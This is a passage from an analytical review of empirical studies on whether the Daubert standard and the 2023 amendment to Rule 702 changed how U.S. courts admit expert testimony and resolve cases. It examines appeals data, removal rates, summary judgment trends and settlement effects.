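The main counter-example comes from criminal cases. In *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, Groscup, Penrod and colleagues (2002) examined appeals court opinions from the five and a half years on either side of Daubert. They read every federal opinion that substantively discussed an expert's admissibility, and a random sample of the far more numerous state opinions. Graduate students trained in law and psychology coded over 100 features of each opinion. In the criminal cases, which involved 693 experts, trial judges had admitted 75% of experts before Daubert and 72% after it.

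| Type of expert | Admitted at trial before | Admitted at trial after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and mental health | 69% | 67% |
| Technical | 90% | 90% |
| Scientific | 66% | 50% |
| Business | 44% | 56% |
| All | 75% | 72% |

None of these changes is statistically significant. For all experts together, the data are consistent with anything from a small rise in admissions to a fall of about ten percentage points. The drop for scientific experts is as large as the change that civil judges reported, but it is based on 136 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Technical experts kept the overall admission rate higher. Nearly all of them were witnesses on police procedure, typically officers explaining how drug dealers work, and a decision about scientific method was unlikely to affect them much.

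A more serious problem is that defendants brought nearly all of the appeals. Trial judges had admitted 96% of the prosecution's experts in this sample and 8% of the defence's, a gap too wide to reflect how trial judges rule in general. Convicted defendants appeal when the judge admitted a prosecution expert or excluded a defence expert. They have no reason to challenge the exclusion of a prosecution expert, so those rulings hardly ever appear in the sample.

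The overall admission rate is therefore a nearly meaningless measure of strictness. About 76% of the appeals concerned a prosecution expert. With 96% of those experts admitted and 8% of the rest, the overall rate is 75%, almost exactly what Groscup and colleagues found. The rate will stay the same as long as the mix of complaints does, even if trial judges become much stricter with both sides.

The "before" group also includes some appeals decided after 1993, because the researchers counted a state case as "after" only if the state had already adopted Daubert. All appeals from states that kept Frye are therefore in the "before" group, even those decided as late as 1998. If Frye judges had also grown stricter, as the convergence thesis holds, the baseline would include part of the effect and the comparison would understate it.

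It is still quite possible that little changed in criminal courts. *The Myth of the Reliability Test*, a later study of state court rulings in criminal cases, found that judges had largely ignored the reliability requirement in Rule 702. Risinger found that criminal defendants almost always lost when they challenged the government's experts. If judges rarely apply a test, introducing it should not change the exclusion rate. The appeals are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, and they are no reason to doubt the rise in civil cases.

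### The reasons judges gave

Exclusions rose, but judges rarely cited the four Daubert factors as reasons. In the 1998 survey, judges who had restricted testimony could select any number of reasons. They most often chose ones that predated Daubert: the testimony was irrelevant (47%), the witness was unqualified (42%) or the testimony would not help the jury (40%). Only 18% said that the expert's principles and methods were unreliable. Fewer than 8% cited general acceptance, peer review or insufficient testing, and under 2% cited an untestable theory or the error rate.

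An unreliable method was among the reasons for restricting testimony in about 7% of all the 1998 trials (18% of the 41% with a restriction). The share of trials with a restriction had risen by 16 points, so unreliable methods cannot account for most of the increase, even if no judge had cited them in 1991. Unreliable data (22% of the judges who restricted testimony) and faulty application to the facts (about 10%) may account for some of the rest, though these groups may overlap because judges could name several reasons for one ruling.

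General acceptance also remained in use. Dixon told Badertscher that judges still often relied on it, and Krafka and colleagues, reviewing RAND's work and an early version of Groscup's, thought it still carried more weight than the new criteria. Groscup and colleagues counted the words courts gave to each topic in criminal appeals before and after Daubert. The average for Frye fell from 136 words to 23, while the average for Daubert rose from 37 to 218. Discussion of testing, peer review and error rates did not increase, and together they averaged 14 words after the decision. General acceptance averaged 12, down from 79. Discussion of Rule 702 grew from 201 words to 334, and only criteria drawn from the Federal Rules were reliably associated with whether courts admitted or excluded the evidence.

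Lawyers in South Carolina adopted the new vocabulary more readily. In the 1991–92 cases, they challenged the substance of an expert's testimony in only two motions, both for irrelevance. In the others they objected to procedural failings, such as not naming the expert in time. In 2005–06, they challenged the substance in 25 motions. In 14 of these they argued that the expert's theory was untestable or the method unsound, usually alongside older objections to qualifications or relevance. They raised error rates and peer review once each and never mentioned general acceptance.

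The judicial opinions RAND studied help explain why the Daubert factors had so little effect. Soon after the decision, judges tended to go through all the factors, and they concentrated on the hard sciences. Over time they scrutinized other kinds of expertise too. They also focused less on the factors and instead examined the expert's underlying theory, methods and procedures. The 2000 amendment then added similar criteria to Rule 702.

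## Whether changing the legal test changes what courts and litigants do

Federal judges excluded more experts in civil cases after 1993, but a before-and-after count can't show that the Daubert test was the reason. The Supreme Court changed the rule for every federal court on the same day, so none kept the old rule as a comparison. The science also kept changing. Cheng and Yoon point out that new studies can strengthen or weaken a theory, so a judge who never changes her standards may exclude an expert one year and admit a similar one five years later.

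States offer a better comparison, because some adopted Daubert after 1993 and others kept Frye. Surveys and interviews in state courts have not produced a clear answer. Jurs and DeVito describe a 2001 survey of 400 state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues. Of those judges, 32% thought the Supreme Court had meant to raise the bar for expert evidence, 23% thought it had meant to lower it, and 36% thought it had meant to do neither. In Delaware, which adopted Daubert in 1999, researchers from the National Center for State Courts interviewed 13 judges and 20 lawyers and concluded that the effect had been minimal compared with what people had feared.

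Counting exclusions would be more objective, but state trial judges seldom publish their rulings. Cheng and Yoon therefore studied a decision by defendants that courts do record.

### The removal rate

Injury suits usually begin in state court, under state law. If the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake (the threshold when Cheng and Yoon wrote), the defendant can remove the case to federal court within thirty days of receiving the complaint. The federal judge still applies the state's law of negligence or product liability but follows federal procedure, including Rule 702. In a Frye state, removal therefore replaces the Frye test with Daubert.

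A defendant who expects Daubert to keep out more of the plaintiff's evidence has a reason to remove the case. If the state then adopts Daubert itself, that reason disappears and removals should fall. Cheng and Yoon measured this with a simple ratio:

removal rate = tort cases removed to federal court in a year ÷ tort cases filed in state court that year

The removal rate is usually around 1% or less, because defendants have no right to remove most of these cases to federal court. Dividing by state court filings keeps the rate from rising simply because more cases were filed that year.

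Settlements and the quality of particular experts distort this measure less than they distort counts of rulings, because defendants must decide whether to move a case to federal court before most cases settle and before they know much about the plaintiff's experts. The measure would fail if defendants removed every case they could, but this seems unlikely. In a 1981 survey that Cheng and Yoon cite, only 55% of out-of-state defence lawyers preferred federal court.

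### Connecticut and New York

Connecticut's courts switched from Frye to Daubert in May 1997, while New York kept Frye. Cheng and Yoon compared Connecticut with five counties in and around New York City that form a single federal district. The two areas are close together and have similar populations and economies, so most outside events should have affected both.

Jurs and DeVito later recounted the removals and published the averages, leaving out 1997 as a year of transition:

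| | 1994–1996 | 1998–2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut (switched to Daubert) | 0.33% | 0.32% | −0.01 |
| New York counties (kept Frye) | 0.58% | 0.71% | +0.13 |

The removal rate fell by 0.01 percentage points in Connecticut and rose by 0.13 points in New York. Connecticut's rate might also have risen if its courts had kept Frye. A difference-in-differences estimate allows for this by subtracting New York's change from Connecticut's, which gives −0.01 − 0.13 = −0.14 percentage points. On this reading, the switch prevented about 27 removals a year in Connecticut, where defendants were removing about 60.

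If the switch had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this far from zero about a third of the time (a p-value of 0.33). The data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of 0.49 points to a rise of 0.21 points. Cheng and Yoon, using slightly different counts, also found no significant effect.

The subtraction makes sense only if the two areas would have moved in parallel without the switch, but they were already diverging before it. In Cheng and Yoon's figures, the New York rate rose from 0.49% to 0.70% between 1994 and 1996, while Connecticut's fell from 0.35% to 0.24%, though both states still used Frye. Between 1996 and 1998, the years on either side of the switch, Connecticut's rate rose by 0.07 points and New York's fell by 0.08. The estimate from those two years alone is +0.15 points, about as large as before but in the opposite direction.

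### Sixteen states

To get more data, Cheng and Yoon extended the analysis to 16 states between 1994 and 2000. They left out states with incomplete records or without a clear Frye or Daubert standard. Their regression does the same kind of subtraction for many states at once. It accounts for each state's usual removal rate and for national changes from year to year, then estimates how much the rate changes when a state follows Daubert.

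The estimate was −0.005 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.95. Giving more weight to states with more cases changed it to +0.02. Using the number of removals instead of the rate gave an estimate of about ten fewer removals per state each year, which was also not significant (p = 0.40).

These results do not rule out an effect. The main regression's 95% confidence interval is −0.18 to +0.17 percentage points. Since the average rate under Frye was 0.78%, adopting Daubert could have changed the removal rate by about a fifth in either direction without Cheng and Yoon detecting it. The evidence is also limited because only five of the 16 states changed their test during those years. Eight used Frye throughout, and three used Daubert or something close to it. Indiana and North Carolina switched in 1995, so each has only one earlier year for comparison, and Alaska switched in 1999, near the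 end of the period.

### A reanalysis with the opposite result

Jurs and DeVito found this result counterintuitive and drew almost four million cases filed between 1990 and 2000 from the same databases. They predicted that if defence lawyers thought Daubert was stricter, removals from Frye states would rise after the federal courts adopted it in 1993 and fall again in any state that later adopted it.

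They tested the rise in 13 states that used Frye in 1993 and for some time afterwards, dropping each state from the year it switched. For the fall, they compared the five states that switched between 1994 and 2000 with eight that kept Frye. They ran each test with two denominators, the tort cases in federal court and the tort cases filed in state court:

| Change in the law | Removals as a share of | Before | After | p-value |
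|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts adopt Daubert | Federal tort cases | 25.9% | 32.7% | below 0.0005 |
| Federal courts adopt Daubert | State tort filings | 0.45% | 0.53% | below 0.0005 |
| State adopts Daubert | Federal tort cases | 30.3% | 25.1% | 0.002 |
| State adopts Daubert | State tort filings | not reported | not reported | not significant |

Jurs and DeVito conclude that civil defendants believe Daubert is the stricter test. Both predictions came true, and the share of federal cases that had been removed from state court returned almost exactly to its starting level.

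But the rise after 1993 also comes from a before-and-after comparison. Every federal court adopted Daubert at once, so the 13 states include no unaffected state to compare against, and anything else that increased removals in the 1990s could explain the rise. Jurs and DeVito argue that removals should also have risen in Arkansas and Oregon, which had Daubert-like tests before 1993, because defendants there no longer gained by staying in state court. In their recount, the rate rose from about 1.3% to 1.6% in Arkansas and from 0.7% to 1.1% in Oregon. These increases fit their theory, but a general upward trend would also produce them. The theory predicts no change only in New Mexico, which adopted Daubert in the same year as the federal courts, and Jurs and DeVito left that state out.

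The removed share of federal cases can also rise because plaintiffs file fewer cases directly in federal court. In an invented example, a federal court has 1,000 tort cases, of which 260 were removed from state court and 740 were filed there directly. If plaintiffs then file 200 fewer, the removed share rises from 26% to 32.5%, although defendants have removed no more cases than before. Measuring removals against state filings avoids this problem and gives a smaller relative increase, 17% instead of 26%.

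The fall after states adopted Daubert is more informative because the eight Frye states serve as a comparison group, but it is also the weaker result. It was statistically significant in only one of four versions of the analysis, a logistic regression on federal cases. A linear regression on the same data found nothing significant, and neither did any analysis using state filings. Jurs and DeVito attribute this to the short periods before or after some of the switches and the small share of suits that involve scientific evidence. Both could plausibly explain why the analyses missed a real effect, but they are also reasons not to rely on the one significant result.

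### Three objections to the earlier study

Jurs and DeVito argue that Cheng and Yoon miscounted removals, included the wrong states and used a dataset too small to reveal the effect.

The complaint about counting is well documented. Jurs and DeVito could reproduce only 15 of the 170 state-by-year removal rates, and only 66 after trying to guess which kinds of case Cheng and Yoon had left out. In the Connecticut and New York data, they could match nearly all the published counts only by dropping three categories of tort, one of them for product liability. According to the codes they list, the matching count kept the other six of the federal database's seven product liability categories, including the main one for personal injuries. It therefore did not leave out product liability altogether, which would be a serious omission in a study of expert evidence.

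The errors affect one of Cheng and Yoon's suggestions. They noticed that removals in five Midwestern and Plains states fell to a low in 1995 and then recovered, and speculated that early reports of Daubert as a win for plaintiffs had discouraged defendants from choosing federal court. In the recount, the 1995 rates in those states are about twice as high and the dip disappears. But correcting the rates did not change the main result. When Jurs and DeVito reran the 16-state regression on their own figures, the p-value was 0.87.

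Jurs and DeVito's objection to the choice of states is less convincing. They say that defendants in states like Arkansas and Oregon responded to Daubert in the opposite way, which would have offset the response elsewhere. But Cheng and Yoon's regression begins in 1994 and compares each state with itself over time. Arkansas, Oregon and New Mexico kept the same legal test throughout that period, so they affect the estimate only by shifting the national trend a little. Jurs and DeVito also left all three states out of their own analysis of state adoption, and they still found no significant effect when they used state filings as the denominator.

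Their point about sample size has some merit, since a study with 110 removal rates can easily miss a modest effect. To address this, they gave every case its own row in the dataset. In the Connecticut comparison, this left the estimate almost unchanged, at −0.13 points instead of −0.14, but cut the p-value from 0.33 to 0.006.

Treating each case as a separate piece of evidence makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Thousands of cases give a very precise measure of Connecticut's removal rate, but only one state switched, and it switched once. Cases from the same state and year are not independent, because many can come from a single wave of litigation. Jurs and DeVito counted 73 removals to Connecticut's federal court in 1994, 260 in 1995 and 71 in 1996, including removals on all grounds, not just those in cases between citizens of different states. If each case is treated as independent,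 such a wave will look like a response to the law. The very small p-values in the rest of their study have the same weakness.

Overall, removal rates leave room for a modest effect when a state adopts Daubert but do not establish one.

### What lawyers believe and what judges do

Even a clear result would be only indirect evidence of how judges rule, because a defence lawyer deciding whether to remove a case considers the difference between state and federal court. Suppose that both kinds of court excluded 40% of challenged experts before 1993 and 60% a few years later. The exclusion rate would have risen by half, but defendants would have no new reason to leave state court. The convergence thesis predicts this pattern, and Cheng and Yoon interpret their finding this way.

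Their data fit this reading but cannot confirm it. They would look the same if the test had never affected anyone, or if lawyers chose courts for other reasons, such as the quality of the judges or a fear of local bias. Most tort suits also do not depend on disputed science. Cheng and Yoon wanted to examine product liability cases separately, where experts matter most, but state and federal records classified them so inconsistently that some removal rates exceeded 100%.

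Lawyers could also be wrong about the courts, though they have good reasons to get this right. They are paid to predict what judges will do, and they choose with a real case at stake, which makes their behaviour better evidence than their answers to a survey. Removal still reveals only what defendants think. Plaintiffs may respond to a stricter test by filing in a different court or not filing at all, and Jurs and DeVito acknowledge that their method misses this. (Eric Helland and Jonathan Klick later studied experts in state courts directly.)

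### What appeals courts did with the 2023 amendment

The December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 is a narrower test of whether wording matters, because it mainly spelled out a burden of proof that already applied.

In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra recalls telling the drafting committee about a 2015 article by Bernstein and Eric Lasker, which described federal courts ignoring parts of the 2000 text. Defence lawyers wanted the committee to name the wrongly decided cases in its official note. The committee refused, and Capra suggests that rulemakers may have to name such cases next time if judges keep relying on them.

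Trial judges were divided at first. *Amended Rule 702 in 2025* (Mickus, 2025) cites an Illinois judge who disregarded older decisions because of the amendment and a Missouri judge who continued to favour admitting experts because the Eighth Circuit had always said to. These examples are useful, but Mickus wants the amendment to succeed. He is a defence lawyer who co-chairs the Rule 702 committee of Lawyers for Civil Justice, a defence-side group. His publisher, the Washington Legal Foundation, campaigns for business interests.

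Appeals courts then began to settle the matter, though not all in the same direction:

| Case | Court | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025) | Federal Circuit, all judges sitting | Overturned a verdict of over $20 million because the trial judge had admitted a damages expert without enough facts |
| *Sprafka v. Medical Device Business Services* (2025) | Eighth Circuit | Upheld an exclusion for lack of a factual basis |
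| *Engilis v. Monsanto* (August 2025) | Ninth Circuit | Upheld an exclusion and denied that judges should presume in favour of admission |
| *Sommerville v. Union Carbide* (August 2025) | Fourth Circuit | Overturned an exclusion by two votes to one |
| *Barry v. DePuy Synthes* (January 2026) | Federal Circuit | Overturned the exclusion of two experts |
| *Hillman v. Toro* (January 2026) | Seventh Circuit | Upheld most exclusions and overturned one |
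| *Rutledge v. Walgreen* (July 2026) | Second Circuit | Overturned the exclusion of four experts and upheld that of two |

The clearest change is in how some lenient courts describe the law. Since 1988, the Eighth Circuit had repeated a general rule that gaps in an expert's facts were for the jury to weigh. In *Sprafka* it accepted such a gap as a reason to exclude testimony, but did not overrule the older cases. The Ninth Circuit had often said that judges should apply Rule 702 with a "liberal thrust" in favour of admission, and in *Engilis* it warned them not to read this as a presumption. Within weeks, trial judges in Arizona and Washington quoted the warning.

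The Fourth Circuit moved the other way. The majority in *Sommerville* relied on a 2017 Fourth Circuit decision and treated weaknesses in the facts an expert relied on as a matter for the jury. It said judges could still exclude unsupported opinions, but not merely because they disagreed with the expert's choice of data. The court later declined to rehear the case.

Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026) argue in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26* that ten of the thirteen federal appeals courts now arguably support the amendment. They prepared the paper for a meeting of the International Association of Defense Counsel, and their count is generous. It includes the Fourth Circuit as a "borderline" member, partly because of a 2021 ruling, issued two years before the amendment took effect. Many of the other decisions they list uphold exclusions. Appeals courts defer to trial judges on expert evidence,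 so a court that upheld an exclusion might also have upheld a decision to admit the same evidence. These decisions are therefore weak evidence that the standard has changed.

Of the seven decisions in the table, one overturned a ruling that had admitted an expert, and four overturned at least part of a ruling that had excluded one. These are prominent cases, not a random sample. Exclusions are also more likely to be appealed, because plaintiffs who lose their only expert have a final defeat to appeal, whereas defendants who fail to exclude one often settle. Still, the pattern does not suggest that appeals courts are all pushing trial judges to exclude more experts.

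*Rutledge* is the most important setback for supporters of strict screening. JURIST's *US appeals court reverses dismissal of Tylenol cases* (2026) reports that the ruling revived hundreds of suits by families who claim that taking Tylenol (acetaminophen) during pregnancy caused autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in their children. The trial judge had dismissed the cases for lack of evidence on causation, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Vacates Expert Exclusions, Restores Suits In Acetaminophen-Autism MDL* (2026). The Second Circuit told judges to find a "middle-ground", which Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* interprets as an attempt to limit overzealous screening.

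The court readmitted some experts but left two excluded, according to Carlson Attorneys' *Second Circuit Reopens the Door for Tylenol Plaintiffs Seeking Answers*, a page aimed at plaintiffs. One had not properly weighed the factors that epidemiologists use to decide whether a link is causal. The other had not explained how the studies he reviewed supported a threshold of 28 days' exposure.

Defence lawyers were unhappy with the reversal. Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, objects that the judges asked whether the experts used generally accepted methods, when they should have asked whether the experts applied those methods reliably and had enough evidence. If he is right, a version of the Frye test influenced a ruling under a rule that the drafters had just amended to make enforcement stricter. The court also observed that researchers had published many relevant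 studies since the trial judge's decision. If the judge reconsiders the evidence in light of those studies and reaches a different result, they may explain the change as much as the amendment does.

### Exclusion rates since the amendment

We need counts of trial judges' rulings to tell whether they now exclude more experts, but few counts come from people without a stake in the answer. The consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA) publishes a count of rulings on experts who estimate damages in patent cases. CRA sells expert testimony to companies on both sides of such disputes, so it has a commercial interest in the subject but no obvious reason to prefer more exclusions or fewer.

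CRA's *Patent damages* (2025) counts an expert as excluded if the judge granted any part of the motion. The exclusion rate was about 46% in 2024, the first full year under the amended rule, compared with 41% in both 2022 and 2023. CRA concludes that the amendment has not had a material effect. An earlier edition reported a higher rate, 49%, for 2021, before the rule changed.

CRA found 165 rulings in 2023 and 159 in 2024, too few to show much more. With samples of that size, a five-point rise is compatible with a true change anywhere between a fall of about 6 points and a rise of about 16. Reliably detecting a real five-point change would require roughly 1,500 rulings from before the amendment and 1,500 from after it. At the present pace, it would take almost ten years to accumulate enough rulings from after the amendment.

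The timing also makes an effect hard to see. CRA's figures stop at the end of 2024, before the Federal Circuit decided *EcoFactor*, which concerned this kind of expert. CRA quotes three judges in other fields who said they would have ruled the same way under the old text, but all three wrote within seven weeks of the amendment, when they had little guidance from higher courts.

Patent damages are also a narrow subject, and we can learn little from them about toxic tort cases, where losing a causation expert usually ends the claim. A better study would use the disagreement between circuits. Judges in the Eighth Circuit had much more reason to change their practice in 2024 and 2025 than judges in circuits that already enforced every requirement of the rule. If exclusions rise more in the Eighth Circuit than in those circuits, the difference is a reasonable estimate of the amendment's effect,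 provided that both groups followed similar trends before it.

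## Whether exclusions ended more cases before trial

A plaintiff who loses a causation expert usually loses the case, so more exclusions should have led to more plaintiffs losing before trial. Cheng and Yoon wrote in 2005 that Daubert had made summary judgment much easier for defendants to win, but the statistical evidence is less clear.

So few cases reach trial that counting trials would not show whether exclusions ended more cases early. *The Visible Trial*, a study of all cases filed in federal district courts from 1980 to 2019, found that fewer than 2% of civil cases went to trial. Judges decided more than 60% of civil cases through judgments and dismissals before trial. Even a large change in how judges treat experts could therefore lower the number of trials only slightly. It could still change how often defendants win summary judgment and how much they pay to settle.

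### Summary judgment from 1975 to 2000

Published opinions can distort the summary judgment rate, just as they distort the exclusion rate, because judges are more likely to write an opinion when they grant summary judgment than when they deny it. The opinions that RAND collected seem relevant because all of them involved a challenged expert, but they may have this bias.

Cecil, Eyre and colleagues (2007), in *Trends in Summary Judgment Practice*, avoided this problem by reading docket sheets, the running lists of what parties file and judges decide in each case. For the Federal Judicial Center, they drew random samples from six district courts, totalling about 15,000 cases that ended in 1975, 1986, 1988, 1989, 1995 or 2000. In their analysis, they left out prisoners' cases and those transferred for joint handling with similar suits from other districts.

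Summary judgment ended 3.7% of cases in 1975 and 7.8% in 2000. The share of cases with at least one motion for summary judgment rose from about 12% to 21%, but it had already reached 17% by 1986, the year the Supreme Court issued three decisions that many lawyers credit with making summary judgment easier to get. Cecil and colleagues suggest that changes to the civil rules in 1980 and 1983, which gave judges more control over cases before trial, may have mattered more than those decisions. Civil rights suits, in which summary judgment had always been common, also made up a growing share of the courts' work. After adjusting for court and type of case, the researchers found no significant change over time in how judges ruled on individual motions.

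Tort cases were a partial exception. Summary judgment ended a significantly larger share of them in 1988, 1995 and 2000 than in 1986. Cecil and colleagues mention Daubert as one possible reason, because its standard is especially hard on tort plaintiffs who need an expert to survive summary judgment. But the increase first appeared five years before Daubert, perhaps because courts disposed of many asbestos cases in 1988. The statistical tests compare each year only with 1986, not 1989 with 1995, so they can't show whether the rate for tort cases rose again after Daubert.

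Samples of all civil cases could easily miss even a large effect on the few that depend on an expert. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that federal courts close 10,000 cases a year and rule on a challenge to an expert in 200 of them. If the share of those 200 that end in summary judgment doubles from 20% to 40%, that adds 40 summary judgments and raises the rate across all cases by 0.4 percentage points. The largest yearly sample that Cecil and colleagues drew had fewer than 3,800 cases, and in samples of that size, chance alone can change the summary judgment rate by about a percentage point between years. A researcher who studied only the 200 cases would correctly report a doubling, even though one who sampled from all 10,000 would probably detect no change.

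### How litigants hide the effect

Steady rates are also hard to interpret because lawyers adjust to the judges they face. Gelbach argues in *Rethinking Summary Judgment Empirics* (2014) that when judges become more willing to grant summary judgment, defendants file motions they would not have filed before. Plaintiffs may settle for less to avoid a ruling. Both responses change which motions reach a judge.

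For example, suppose that defendants file 40 motions a year and judges grant 20. Judges then become stricter with plaintiffs and would grant 30 of the same 40. But 15 of the 30 plaintiffs who would now lose expect this and settle before the defendant files. That leaves 25 of the original motions, of which judges grant 15. Defendants also file 15 new motions against plaintiffs with stronger cases, and judges grant five. The total is again 40 motions and 20 grants, so the published rates are unchanged even though judges have become much stricter and 15 plaintiffs have settled for less.

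So the stable results for individual motions in the Federal Judicial Center's study don't show whether judges changed the standard they applied, because the results could be stable either way.

Litigants' responses can increase the number of cases that reach a ruling. Gelbach notes that Samuel Issacharoff and George Loewenstein suggested easier summary judgment may discourage early settlement, because a defendant with a good chance of winning outright has less reason to pay beforehand. The same could be true of a defendant who expects to exclude the plaintiff's expert.

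### What happened after judges ruled on experts

Cooper took a more direct approach, following cases after a judge had ruled on a challenge to an expert. The study covered 2,127 challenges in 1,017 private civil cases from 2003 to 2014, taken from a commercial database that tracks Daubert motions. The cases were heard by 562 judges in 91 of the 94 federal district courts, and about half were torts. Cooper left out challenges about technicalities, such as naming an expert too late, and cases that settled before the judge ruled.

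In the sample, 69% of the rulings come from just two years, 2006 and 2013, according to the list by year in *Judicial Treatment of Daubert Motions* (Cooper, 2015), an earlier draft of the same study. All the rulings came at least ten years after Daubert, so they can show what tends to follow an exclusion but not whether Daubert changed those outcomes.

About 62% of the cases settled, 18% ended in summary judgment and 20% went to trial. That trial share is at least ten times the share for federal civil cases overall, so disputes in which a judge rules on an expert are unusually hard to resolve. Parties filed 74% of the challenges before or with motions for summary judgment, and nearly all the rest after the summary judgment ruling.

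Defendants have more to gain from excluding an expert because plaintiffs bear the burden of proof, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2016). In Cooper's results, however, plaintiffs seem to have gained more. Plaintiffs who got some defence testimony excluded won 42% of the cases that did not settle, compared with 29% for those who tried and failed. When defendants got testimony excluded, plaintiffs won 25%, compared with 31% when defendants tried and failed, a difference that was not statistically significant.

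The summary judgment figures are even more surprising. Cases ended that way after 18.9% of successful defence challenges and 18.5% of unsuccessful ones.

These percentages count motions, so a case with five challenges counts five times, and the rulings in it may conflict. Cooper therefore also reports on cases with a single challenge. The numbers of cases in this table are worked back from his percentages:

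| Only challenge in the case | Cases | Settled | Summary judgment | Trial | Plaintiff won, if not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's, successful | 59 | 71% | 7% | 22% | 11 of 17 |
| Plaintiff's, unsuccessful | 81 | 59% | 16% | 25% | 10 of 33 |
| Defendant's, successful | 227 | 63% | 22% | 15% | 23 of 84 |
| Defendant's, unsuccessful | 171 | 60% | 23% | 18% | 22 of 69 |

(Cooper prints 21% for summary judgment in the second row, but the row would then add up to 105%, and 16% fits his other figures.)

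The data do not establish that plaintiffs' challenges matter more than defendants'. Plaintiffs who won their only challenge succeeded in 11 of 17 cases (65%). If two of those 11 had lost, the difference from plaintiffs whose challenge failed would no longer be significant. In the full sample, a successful challenge is associated with a gain of 13.5 percentage points for plaintiffs and 5.4 for defendants, a difference of about 8 points with a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way.

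It is also unclear whether winning the challenge caused plaintiffs' later success. A plaintiff with a strong case and good lawyers is more likely to win a challenge to the other side's expert and to win at trial, and a defendant who has to rely on a poor expert may have a poor defence.

### Why defence wins made so little difference

Excluding a plaintiff's expert had almost no relation to summary judgment, which still needs explaining. Cooper suggests a selection effect, in which plaintiffs who lost crucial testimony settled or lost at summary judgment, leaving for trial the cases that could do without it. This may be why plaintiffs still won 18 of 35 trials after losing all or part of their only challenged expert's testimony. But it can't explain the other results, because settlements and summary judgment losses should then have been more common after successful defence challenges, and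 they were about equally common whether or not the challenge succeeded.

Of the 1,707 expert rulings whose timing Cooper reports, judges made 513 before ruling on summary judgment, 599 at the same time and 595 afterwards. In the last group, the case had already survived summary judgment, so excluding the expert could not have caused a defeat at that stage. Including these rulings, which are more than a third of the total, can therefore only weaken the measured relationship between exclusion and defeat at summary judgment.

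Many of the other exclusions did not end the case. About half of the successful defence motions removed only part of the expert's proposed testimony. Some of the experts were accountants or economists, who often testify about how much the plaintiff is owed. Without that testimony, a plaintiff may recover less but can still prove that the defendant was at fault.

The sample also leaves out many of the plaintiffs most at risk from a ruling, because Cooper dropped cases that settled before one. Plaintiffs who waited for a ruling probably had a better chance of keeping their expert, or could manage without one.

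Finally, a judge may admit an expert but find the evidence insufficient, as some did in the Bendectin cases. The case then counts as a failed defence challenge followed by summary judgment. Enough rulings of this kind would make the two rates look alike even if exclusion decided the outcome of other cases.

These explanations are compatible, and Cooper's figures do not show how much each contributes. A better test would compare complete exclusions with complete admissions, using only tort cases in which the judge ruled on the plaintiff's sole causation expert before deciding on summary judgment. The effect should be much larger in those cases than in a sample that includes contract disputes, partial exclusions and rulings that came too late to affect summary judgment.

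### Settlements for different amounts

Most of the cases settled, and the effect of an exclusion may lie mainly in the price. In the standard economic model that Cooper uses, two sides fail to settle when they are too far apart about who will win. Suppose the plaintiff thinks she will win with probability P and the defendant puts her chance at Q. Both expect damages of D, and each would spend c on further litigation. The plaintiff will accept anything above PD − c, and the defendant will pay anything up to QD + c. They can agree only if

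(P − Q) × D < 2c

In Cooper's example, a plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 80% and the defendant puts it at 30%. With $1 million at stake and legal costs of $100,000 each, the plaintiff wants at least $700,000 and the defendant will pay at most $400,000, so they don't settle.

Now the judge rules on the plaintiff's expert, and the ruling brings their estimates together:

| Ruling on the plaintiff's expert | Chance both sides now expect | Lowest the plaintiff accepts | Highest the defendant pays |
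|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80% and 30% | $700,000 | $400,000 |
| Excluded | 10% | $0 | $200,000 |
| Admitted | 60% | $500,000 | $700,000 |

The case can settle after either ruling. If the parties split the difference, the exclusion costs the plaintiff $500,000, but a researcher who sees only whether cases settled would record the same outcome. This fits Cooper's finding that 62% of cases settled whether the defence challenge succeeded or failed. Cooper could not observe settlement amounts, which are usually confidential. Defendants may therefore have gained a great deal from exclusions without any change in the number of settlements or summary judgments.

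Other evidence supports the idea that rulings on experts help the parties agree. A South Carolina lawyer, quoted by Cooper from the earlier study of that state's federal court, said these rulings help each side judge the strength of its case. The same study reported that serious settlement talks usually follow when a judge refuses to exclude the plaintiff's expert.

It is less certain whether the outcome of the challenge also affects settlement. In the draft, 71% of cases settled after a plaintiff won the only challenge and 59% after a plaintiff lost it, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Cooper thought this was because defendants became more willing to settle after losing an expert. In the later report, Cooper adjusted for other features of the cases and found no measurable effect on settlement.

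*Information and settlement* (Cooper, 2017) covered the same number of motions and cases but found instead that settlement was less likely after a defendant won a challenge and more likely after a plaintiff did. This could happen if defendants who have excluded an expert see no reason to pay and seek judgment instead. But the analyses appear to use the same data, so the difference in results probably comes from the statistical method.

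### Waiting for a ruling

Judges took an average of 84 days to decide a challenge after receiving the last brief. Cooper found that cases with slower rulings also settled more slowly. The 2017 article estimates a 4 to 7% reduction in the settlement rate for each month of waiting. He attributes about 70% of this reduction to the parties communicating less while they wait.

Some of his earlier descriptions greatly exaggerate the effect. In the draft, he says settlement was nearly ten times less likely with a typical wait of 51 days than with a wait of about a week, but his estimates imply a reduction of about 9%. In both 2015 versions, he says cases with a 210-day wait were three times less likely to settle than those with a typical wait, but the estimated effect of 0.2% a day implies a settlement rate only about a quarter lower.

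Even the smaller figures are probably too high, because Cooper left out cases that settled before a ruling. No case in the sample could therefore settle while its challenge was pending, so a judge who takes six months to rule adds six months without a settlement, even if waiting has no effect on the parties. Controlling for the type of case, the court and the number of challenges, as Cooper does, does not remove this problem. The 2017 article has the same number of cases and probably also leaves out those that settled before a ruling. If so, some of what it attributes to a lack of communication comes from excluding parties who did communicate and settled.

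Cooper also calls the rulings turning points because a quarter of the cases ended within 36 days of one. That timing is suggestive, but judges often decided on the expert and on summary judgment together. Some of those cases ended because the judge dismissed the claim that day, not because the parties responded to the ruling on the expert.

Cases that end before trial can still last for years. On average, parties filed challenges more than two years after the lawsuit began. Cases that ended in summary judgment lasted 983 days on average and those that went to trial 1,069, a difference of less than three months. By then both sides had probably paid for most of the investigation and the experts' reports.

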